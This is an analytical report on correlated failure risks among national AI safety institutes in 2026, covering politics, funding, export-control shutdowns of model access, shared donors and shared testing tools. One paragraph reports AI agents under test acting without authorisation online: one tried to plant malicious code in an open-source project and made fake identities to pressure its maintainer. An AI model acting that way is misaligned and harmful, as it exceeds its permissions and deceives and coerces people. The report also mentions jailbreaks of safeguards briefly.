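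Looking for weaknesses in DeepSeek's models is still safety research, but an institute that is supposed to help American companies compete has a reason to publicise the flaws of foreign models and keep quiet about those of American ones. The institute did continue to test American models. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, quotes a statement by Anthropic that the institute's researchers had tested Anthropic's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in repeating praise of its own product, but the statement suggests that the technical work was continuing.

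By November 2026 the institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now also uses the term as the title of its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The page dates from 2017, and under its new title it describes ordinary research, testing and standards work, so the change in vocabulary is a poor guide to how much NIST itself has changed.

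### The American institute in 2026

The institute's budget stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure was a maximum, since Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's wording as "up to" $10 million. But the institute lacked stable leadership and control over its own publications.

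The leadership problem began before 2026. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, was leaving and that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. In April 2026, Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days because of ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July.

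Fall's resignation may be less significant than it seems. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who described the appointment as interim from the start. But the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, said in July that it expected to name a successor within weeks, and in November the head of NIST was still running the institute as well.

The institute's publications were under pressure by May. It announced new agreements to test companies' models, and a few days later staff received an unexplained order to take down the web page, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). In June the administration told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, describes this as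 a pause while agencies carried out a new executive order. Officials were worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they expected the institute to keep testing models internally.

Withholding details that would help attackers is reasonable, but officials seem to have stopped the reports altogether. The institute was still not publishing its research five months later.

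In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding, and an informal arrangement doesn't change who legally runs the institute. But the June order had already reduced the institute's independence by letting outsiders decide what it could publish.

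Other agencies took over part of the institute's role. According to Budd's letter, the executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the NSA also decides which models are advanced enough for the government to review before release, though developers submit models voluntarily. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that the institute was absent.

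The United States as a whole may therefore have gained testing capacity in 2026 even as its institute was losing independence. But this new capacity offers other countries less insurance, because an evaluator in Singapore can learn from a public report but not from a classified one unless the American government shares it.

The causes also look mostly local. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way struggle between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and factions friendly to the AI industry, much of it over which agency should test powerful models. According to unnamed sources in the Journal's article, some officials believed that the executive order was giving a new group work that the institute already did. A rivalry like this can damage the US institute even if other governments continue to support theirs.

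### Support in Congress

While the White House was restricting the institute, members of both parties in Congress were trying to strengthen it. In June, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the institute in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told the committee in July that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources".

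Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, also gave the institute its own section in a broader draft law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In April, 26 organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and a software industry association, had asked Congress for more money for NIST and the institute in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). OpenAI has also called for a stronger institute. This is a lot of organised support for an obscure technical institute with a $10 million budget.

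None of it had produced extra money by early December. Authorising a sum only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate appropriation has to provide the money. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's main research programmes by $119 million, or about 14%, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for NIST's AI research. Negotiations were continuing in November, and the temporary law funding the government was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

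Establishing the institute in law might not solve its main problem either. A president would find it harder to abolish, but officials could still tell its staff to withhold their findings unless the law protected its right to publish. Congress controls the institute's money, but the executive branch can order the institute to stay silent, which may explain why it kept its budget and lost its independence.

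### Britain's output and Germany's new institute

Britain's institute has had no comparable trouble. It has more than 100 technical staff and describes itself as "scaling quickly", though on a recruitment page. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The figure reported for 2024 was higher, more than £100 million, but it may have covered more than one year, so the difference is poor evidence of a cut.

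The British institute has also kept publishing. In one recent study, it found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another study, on how AI models persuade people, appeared in the journal Science.

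An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that the institute was independent. AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. Wählisch recounts that the institute's own team discovered the problem and made it public. An institute that needed a minister's approval to publish might well have kept this embarrassing failure quiet.

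The incident also suggests that an institute could cause its own closure, since a worse accident could turn even a friendly government against it. But for now, some of the pressure in Britain comes from people who want the government to do more. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and an initial version was operating by early August. The government calls it a virtual institution. It draws on two existing agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security covering security and the Federal Network Agency covering safety. The institute will have no regulatory powers. According to Pralle and colleagues, the government plans to expand it later but has not yet settled its legal form, location or the limits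 of its mandate.

This adds less to the world's capacity than another institute like Britain's would. An institution made up of parts of other agencies is also presumably easy to dissolve. However, those agencies have other work and would continue without it, so some of the expertise would probably survive.

### Did Claude Mythos lead governments to expand?

An alarming event that affects many countries at once can also help AI safety institutions, by persuading governments that they need to test models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with powerful cyber abilities, is a good test of this. In spring 2026, instead of releasing it fully to the public, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws.

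If Mythos was a helpful common shock, several governments should have added capacity soon afterwards, mainly to deal with cyber risks. Two did, through an American executive order and a German decision that came six days apart. Germans had publicly debated whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system, and Pralle and colleagues read the council's decision as mainly concerned with cybersecurity. The American order followed what The Next Web called a "security panic" over the model.

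Mythos can't be the whole explanation, though. Germany had promised to support the development of such institutes in a 2024 declaration in Seoul, and researchers had proposed a broad design for a German one in October 2025. Mythos probably influenced the timing and the focus on cyber risks more than the basic idea. No clear evidence shows that it led Britain to expand its institute, and the response of the other eight members is unknown. A shock that affects two governments is still a common shock, but two cases are too few to establish a worldwide expansion.

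Mythos had opposite effects on the two countries' institutes. Germany responded by founding one. The United States gave new testing powers to intelligence and security agencies and stopped its institute from publishing. In the five-institute example, a common shock closes every institute it reaches. Mythos instead seems to have increased the demand for testing in both countries, while domestic politics determined who did the testing and whether the public saw the results.

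Helpful shocks also make correlations harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scare in one year out of ten raises the budgets of two institutes by half. In the remaining years, each institute has an independent 10% chance of losing half its budget, and otherwise its budget doesn't change. The correlation between the two budget changes is 0.57, almost entirely because the budgets rise together. When one institute loses half its budget, the chance that the other does too is 10%, barely above the usual 9%. Someone who looked only at the correlation could therefore underestimate how much protection the institutes offer each other. Share prices showed the reverse pattern, with falls more closely linked than rises.

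### Which kinds of failure moved together?

The move from safety towards security is the only change that clearly appeared in more than one institute. Britain went first and the United States followed four months later. The United States may have imitated Britain, or British ministers may have been preparing for a new American government, but this doesn't look like a sudden shock that hit both at once. The consequences also differed, since Britain kept most of its research programme while the American institute took on a more commercial and nationalistic mission.

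The available evidence shows a loss of independence only in the United States. Neither of the two institutes with known budgets had a documented cut, and none of the four established institutes whose status is known closed. This is only weakly reassuring, because in the five-institute example the shock that closes all five has a 3% chance each year, so two years would pass without it 94% of the time.

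The growth in 2026 could also leave institutes with the same gap. The new American process measures only cyber abilities, and concern about those abilities also prompted Germany's decision, although proposals for its institute extend to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to the loss of human control over AI. If other governments also expand mainly in cyber testing, total capacity could rise while very few institutes study how to control an AI system that resists its operators. Cutting Britain's research on alignment and control would then do great damage, even if every institute's budget had risen that year.

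## What do institutions in different countries depend on in common?

A shared dependency is something that institutions in several countries all need and that one foreign government, company or donor can withhold. Losing it could make every AI safety institute in the network fail at the same time, even if each kept its budget and political support at home. The clearest example is access to American models, which the US government restricted twice in 2026. Nonprofits in different countries also rely on the same donors, and many evaluators run their tests on the same software.

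### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was in the same class as the company's Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards so that the general public could use it. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter told the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally, this meant Anthropic would need an export licence before any foreign person could use the models (S&P Global, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

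Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

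Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted companies and agencies, all American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

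One letter therefore cut off users in every country for more than two weeks, whatever their governments thought about AI. Different election dates and multi-year budgets did not prevent this. At a G7 summit that month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" in depending on a single provider.

### Did foreign institutes lose access?

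Foreign institutes probably lost access to the two models, but the best evidence concerns ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which isn't an AI safety institute. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access after the order. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

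The evidence for Britain's institute is indirect. The order covered any foreign national, which would include most of the institute's staff, and the government failed to get an exemption. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both models before release and that the models were now unavailable worldwide. No one in the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said whether the institute still had some form of private access.

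Even if the institute had no access to the model, the damage was limited. It had already tested the model before release, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The institute would mainly have lost the chance to examine the disputed jailbreak while the two sides argued about it. British ministers might have wanted to know whether the American government was right to be alarmed, and their evaluators would have struggled to tell them without the model.

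### The autumn dispute over British testing

The June order affected foreign institutes only because they were among the foreign users of two products. In the autumn, however, American officials singled out Britain's institute.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand, although it had given access to comparable American bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company gave no public reason. OpenAI let the institute test its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it on 3 September.

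On 22 September, both companies released further models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

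On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Some important details are uncertain, including how long the restriction lasted. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports. If the restriction began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days.

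Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is also unclear. Butcher says a White House order in September prompted the decision, but the model came out on September 1, so either the White House acted earlier or Anthropic had another reason. Officials were probably involved, since Anthropic said at the time that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. The senior official told Politico that American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That would explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1, but it fits GPT-6 Astra only if American testers had finished with that model before British testers began.

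Neither company said which models the request covered, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats it as applying to the models of 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). The evidence for the reversal is also thin. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, relies on The Telegraph's account, and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies responded immediately.

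### Several companies, one government

An institute that tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has something closer to one source of access than three if a single office in Washington can ask all three companies to withhold access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by July, American officials were already choosing which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

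The autumn request named only Britain's institute, but the official's reason would apply equally to Japan's or Canada's. The request may have omitted other institutes because few of them get unreleased models.

Analysts disagreed about whether withholding Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called it "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The White House's request two weeks later seemed to support this view.

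The reversal counts against McBride's view. American companies also gain from British testing. Anthropic cited the British institute's work when it defended Fable 5's safeguards, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. That gives Britain bargaining power that Kenya's institute presumably lacks.

Both restrictions ended within weeks, so model access may be a dependency that fails often but briefly. These losses were much shorter than the closure of an institute, which might take years to rebuild, but they came at bad times. The US government cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of Fable's release, and Britain did not have access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch. The timing is probably not a coincidence, because American officials want to restrict access when a new model has unusual cyber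 abilities. Foreign institutes are therefore most likely to lose access when they have the most to test.

### Can a law guarantee access?

Britain's institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. In the Lords debate in June, one peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay dangerous launches. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the account, and said the government preferred to leave regulation to each sector's existing regulator.

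The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which lets it demand information and documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models (Article 91). Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the models itself, require access to them and appoint independent experts to do the work, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence research institute. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American government's early access, for which the threshold is classified.

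But legal powers can also make companies more guarded. RUSI notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may show more to a British evaluator that can only advise than to a European one that can fine it. ENISA, a separate EU agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still didn't have Mythos 5.1. The EU's powers also apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so they may not cover a model available only to American organisations.

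A European or British law would not have solved the problem in June, because Anthropic was under a binding American order and could not have obeyed both governments. It might have helped in the autumn, when the White House had only made a request. A company that wanted to keep working with foreign evaluators could have replied that the law required it to. A right of access is useful against a reluctant company or informal pressure, but probably not against a formal export control.

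Another possibility is to depend less on American models. In the same debate, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model could be useful for research on safety methods, but evaluators could not use it to find out what the newest American model can do. An institute needs to know that if people in its country are going to use the American model.

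Home-grown models can also depend on other countries for the chips they are trained on. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry. Its planned computing cluster will contain about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it will still be exposed to American export rules. An institute that replaced American models with domestic ones trained on American chips would still depend on the United States.

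### Money from the same donors

Government institutes get their money from separate treasuries, but many nonprofits in different countries share donors. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the AI safety funding counted for 2025, and the three largest funders together provided about nine-tenths. Even if the funders' finances were entirely unrelated, this funding would be less diversified than if two donors each gave half.

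Their finances are also partly linked. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic early on. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore shrink both fortunes in the same year, though the effect on their grants would depend on what else they own and how they plan their giving.

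The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, shows how losing a major donor can put promised funding at risk. In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, only part of it for AI safety. On 10 November, as FTX was failing, the fund's entire team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

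Grantees in several countries lost the same source of income in the same week, regardless of the quality of their work. Their own governments had taken no action against them.

Groups that had never taken money from FTX also suffered. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, paused most new commitments in these areas while it reconsidered its plans. It said it would have to become more selective because more projects were competing for its money. This resembles the forced selling that spreads trouble between markets, except that Open Philanthropy was still solvent and the pressure came from the extra applicants.

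A donor's bankruptcy can also threaten money it has already given, because creditors can sometimes recover payments that a company made before it failed. The British and American charities of Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Being in two countries didn't protect them, because the claim depended on who had given them the money.

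The field recovered. Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded grantees, and in 2025, under its new name, it gave AI safety about three times as much as the Future Fund had committed to all its causes by mid-2022. But when a surviving donor fills the gap, the field relies more on that donor, so losing it could do more harm than the first failure did.

Nonprofits can also lose a donor that remains solvent. A foundation could change its priorities, or a hostile American government could restrict the foundation's grants to foreign organisations. In the second case, a political shock in the United States would reduce funding for nonprofits in London and elsewhere, even if their own governments supported them.

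### The same software and methods

Evaluators in different countries also share tools. Britain's institute created Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. A small institute can therefore focus on choosing good tasks instead of writing all the surrounding software.

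Depending on Inspect is different from depending on model access. Britain can't withdraw Inspect in a crisis, because anyone can copy the code and keep developing it. If the British institute closed, other users would lose the people who maintain the software, but their tests would still run the next day. Sharing Inspect therefore clearly helps protect against closure.

Institutes that use the same test settings might all make the same mistake. Suppose a common setting stops the model after 50 attempts at a cyberattack, when a determined criminal would let it make 5,000. Five institutes could use that setting, find the model harmless, and take their agreement as strong confirmation. This would not count as institutional failure, because none of them would have closed or lost money, but their work on that model would offer no more protection than one institute's.

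As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of five institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it 0.03% of the time. If a flaw in their shared software accounts for half of each institute's 20%, all five miss it at least 10% of the time, another example of a common-shock floor. The nine AI judges in Kohli's study had the same weakness. The comparison is fairly direct because Inspect users can have one AI model grade another's answers.

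Separate software would have drawbacks too. Five small teams writing five private tools would probably make more mistakes in total, and fewer people would check each tool. With open software, one user can find a flaw and fix it for everybody. Shared methods also make results comparable. If two institutes get different answers using the same method, they learn something about the model or their tests, whereas with different methods they might just have measured different things.

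The risk also depends on which parts they share. Sharing the code that sends questions to a model and records its answers adds little risk, because that code involves few debatable assumptions. Sharing decisions about what to test, how hard to push the model and what counts as a dangerous result is more worrying, because errors in those decisions are much harder to notice. Institutes might also want a respected colleague's advice most on those decisions. After Britain's institute evaluated Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

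### When everyone spreads risk in the same way

Having more donors, more sources of models and more tools makes each institution safer, but it can also make the institutions more likely to fail together.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models banks that each divide their money among the same set of risky assets and fail if their total losses are too large. A single bank can reduce its risk by spreading its money across the assets, because a bad loss on one is then less likely to ruin it. But if every bank holds the same mixture of assets, any combination of losses that ruins one bank ruins them all.

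A regulator faces a dilemma if it thinks that ten banks failing at once is more than ten times as bad as one bank failing. It would want the banks to hold different mixtures of assets, even though some of them would then be more likely to fail alone.

The same thing can happen with donors. As an invented example, suppose there are two nonprofits in different countries and two donors, A and B. Each year, each donor independently cuts its grants by between 0% and 50%, with every size of cut equally likely. A nonprofit closes if it loses more than 45% of its income.

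| How the two nonprofits are funded | A given nonprofit closes | Both close | At least one closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on donor A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One relies on A, the other on B | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| One gets 70% from A and 30% from B, the other the reverse | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Both get half from each donor | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If each nonprofit has one donor, it closes in the 10% of years when that donor cuts more than 45%. Splitting each nonprofit's income evenly between the two donors reduces that to 2%, because it then closes only if both donors make large cuts in the same year. But both nonprofits then close in the same years, so the chance of losing both doubles from 1% to 2%. Compared with an even split, the 70/30 arrangement makes each nonprofit only slightly less safe and reduces the chance of losing both by almost a third.

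The first row is the closest to AI safety funding today, and it has the highest chance of losing both. Moving from one dominant donor to two would be a large improvement, even if every nonprofit then chose the same even split between them. The problem Beale and colleagues identified matters more once a field has several donors of similar size.

AI safety institutes may already share a dependence through their access to models. An institute that wants to protect itself will seek agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that a dispute with one company leaves it with the other two. If ten institutes do this, each is better protected against that risk, but all ten are exposed to the same decisions by the White House. None has much reason to choose differently on its own, since its government wants it to test the leading models. The institutes are therefore unlikely to choose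 different mixes of companies unless they or their funders plan this together.

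## Where does the comparison with finance break down, and can the correlation be measured?

Banks that all hold the same assets are a fair comparison for AI safety institutes that all test the same American models. But institutes differ from loans and shares in several ways, some of which make joint failure less likely and some of which make it more harmful. Investors can also study decades of crashes, whereas the oldest AI safety institute is only about three years old.

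### How an institute differs from an investment

A share price can collapse in an afternoon when investors panic. An institute has no market price, so this kind of panic can't affect it, and sudden joint failures should be less common than in markets. But investors can also use prices as warnings and as a long record to study. An institute could lose its best staff months before any outsider noticed.

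Investors who see trouble coming can sell, but governments and donors can't move a testing team abroad in a week, so they have to rely on whatever capacity is already there. Closing an institute is also slow. It usually takes a budget round or a reorganisation, which gives others time to hire its staff. Model access can disappear much faster, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

Institutional failures are also often partial or reversible. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218 of 561 international organisations founded since 1815 had ended by 2015. Some reached the end of a fixed term or fell out of use, while members dissolved, replaced or merged others. For example, two European space organisations merged in 1975 to form the European Space Agency, so counting them as dead would wrongly suggest that Europe had given up on space. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and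 started again in 2012, although most organisations inactive for more than ten years stayed inactive.

Reversible failures strengthen the case for spreading institutes across countries, since some can keep working while others recover. But they also make failure harder to measure. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, a study of 483 Dutch agencies founded between 1945 and 2012, found that different kinds of reorganisation had different causes. A single correlation for "failure" would therefore combine events with different causes.

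One institute can't simply replace another in the way that a pound gained on Japanese shares makes up for a pound lost on British ones. Suppose only Britain could test whether AI models help with biological weapons, only Germany could test whether they help with cyberattacks, and each institute had an independent 10% chance of closing in a year. At least one kind of testing would stop in 19% of years. If both institutes could do both jobs, testing would stop in 1% of years. This weakens the case for spreading institutes across countries, because total staff and budgets overstate what the surviving institutes could do.

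Buying a few shares in a company hardly affects its chance of failing, but opening an institute abroad might affect what a government does with its institute at home. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that their survival depended more on politics than on performance. Much of the risk of closure depends on ministers' decisions, and ministers can take other countries' institutes into account. Canada might close its institute because Britain has a good one, or expand it because Britain's has closed. A hostile government might also put pressure on capacity that others had placed abroad to escape its influence.

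Free-riding of this kind would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second institute. If a lone institute has a 10% yearly risk of closing, two independent institutes are less likely to both close in a year unless the risk to each rises to about 32%.

Government institutes also face nothing like forced selling, which favours spreading them. Nonprofits that share a donor don't have this advantage.

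### What three quiet years can show

No common shock has closed every AI safety institute since Britain founded the first one in 2023, but this is weak evidence that such a shock is unlikely. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) offers a way to measure how weak, developed for banks whose borrowers have never defaulted. The method finds the highest failure rate at which a record with no failures would still have a reasonable chance (such as 5%) of occurring.

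Suppose a common shock has the same chance p of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of three years without one is (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

Three quiet years are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 63%. The true figure is probably much lower, but the record alone can't rule out one that high.

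It is tempting to get more data by watching more countries. If ten institutes failed independently, three years would provide 30 observations, which would limit each institute's risk fairly well. The table compares this with the limit on a common shock:

| Years without any closure | Highest yearly risk for each of ten independent institutes | Highest yearly chance of a shock that closes all ten |
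|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The last column would be the same for a hundred institutes. A shock that reaches every country either happens in a given year or doesn't, so each year gives only one observation, however many countries we watch. Ruling out an annual chance above the 3% used in the five-institute example would take 99 years without such a shock.

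If failures are only partly correlated, observing more institutions helps to bound the failure rate, though less than observing the same ones for more years. In one of Pluto and Tasche's examples, none of 300 borrowers defaults in a year. The upper limit on their default rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.99% if they are independent and 2.78% if they are modestly correlated. With the same correlation and still no defaults, the limit would be 1.45% for 700 borrowers over one year and 0.37% for the original 300 over five years.

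We could also update a prior belief about the chance of a common shock, but the estimate would depend mostly on the starting assumption. If we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, three quiet years leave an average estimate of 20%. If we start at 3%, with as much confidence as 33 years of data would justify, we end at 2.8%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) found a similar problem in lending, where cautious and neutral starting assumptions gave significantly different results for small groups of borrowers with strongly correlated defaults, but nearly the same results when defaults were independent.

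The suspension of June 2026 may have been a common shock to model access. If we count it, one of the three years on record had such a shock, and the same method puts the yearly chance anywhere from about 2% to 86%.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of termination may also be too optimistic. *Political learning from rare events* (2004) examined US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that their risk of termination peaked five years after founding. If AI safety institutes follow the same pattern, those founded in 2023 and 2024 will face their highest risk at about the same time, around 2028 and 2029.

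### Longer records from other institutions

Central banks are a useful comparison because governments can grant them independence and take it away. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries between 1970 and 2023. In about 9,100 country-years, 74 reforms reduced a central bank's legal independence, or about one per 123 country-years. At that rate, a group of ten institutions would undergo one such reform roughly every 12 years on average.

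This base rate is of little use for estimating the chance of joint failure. There are also fewer independent observations than the total, because nearly 16% come from countries that share a regional central bank, where one legal change affects several countries at once.

Romelli (2024), in *New data and recent trends in central bank independence*, counted 279 increases and 91 decreases in independence across 155 countries over a century. Most of the wave of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis strengthened independence, particularly that of governors and boards, while the decreases were linked to central banks' role in supervising other banks. The same shock therefore pushed legal independence in both directions, which suggests that a common shock may not harm every institution it reaches.

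Both datasets measure what is written in law, so a similar index for AI safety institutes could easily have missed the American institute's loss of independence in 2026.

The record for international organisations is even longer and includes some common shocks. In later work, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that their death rates were highest in the 1930s and 1940s, followed by the 1910s and 1990s. These decades coincide with the Great Depression, two world wars and the end of the Cold War, which suggests that the pattern is not just chance. Many more organisations survived such upheavals than died in them. Technical bodies were also less likely to die than security organisations, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety institutes. But an international organisation has several member governments that might save it, whereas most AI safety institutes depend on one.

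*Political learning from rare events* found that American agencies were less likely to be terminated when deficits were high. A budget crisis that hit many countries might therefore threaten small institutes less than the aid cuts of 2025 suggest.

### Does political risk move together across countries?

Indices of political risk provide much more data than closures do. Bruegel's *The growing impact of political risk on financial markets* (2026) reports that one common factor explains more than half of the variation in a widely used set of ratings for 42 countries. If the factor affected every country equally, any two ratings would have a correlation of about 0.5, and the 42 countries would count as about two independent ones. The actual number of independent countries could well be higher, because some countries' ratings may improve when others' get worse.

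Stock returns also suggest that countries share some political risk. *Global political risk and international stock returns* (2023) identified a global political risk factor that earned investors a premium of 11% a year. Investors shouldn't earn extra for a risk they could remove by spreading their money, so Bruegel concludes that diversifying across countries can't eliminate political risk.

That is good evidence against treating countries' politics as independent, but the ratings cover conditions such as corruption, armed conflict and the rule of law. A country could score well on all of these and still close its AI safety institute.

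Studies of policy uncertainty, which use indices based on newspaper coverage, come closer to measuring tail dependence. In *Reconstruction and dynamic dependence analysis of global economic policy uncertainty*, Liu, Zheng and Drakeford (2019) compared indices for 20 countries with a global index between 2003 and 2018. They judged the Student t copula, which has tail dependence, the best fit for 18 of the countries. The link to the global index was about 38% stronger in developed countries, which make up most of the AI safety network.

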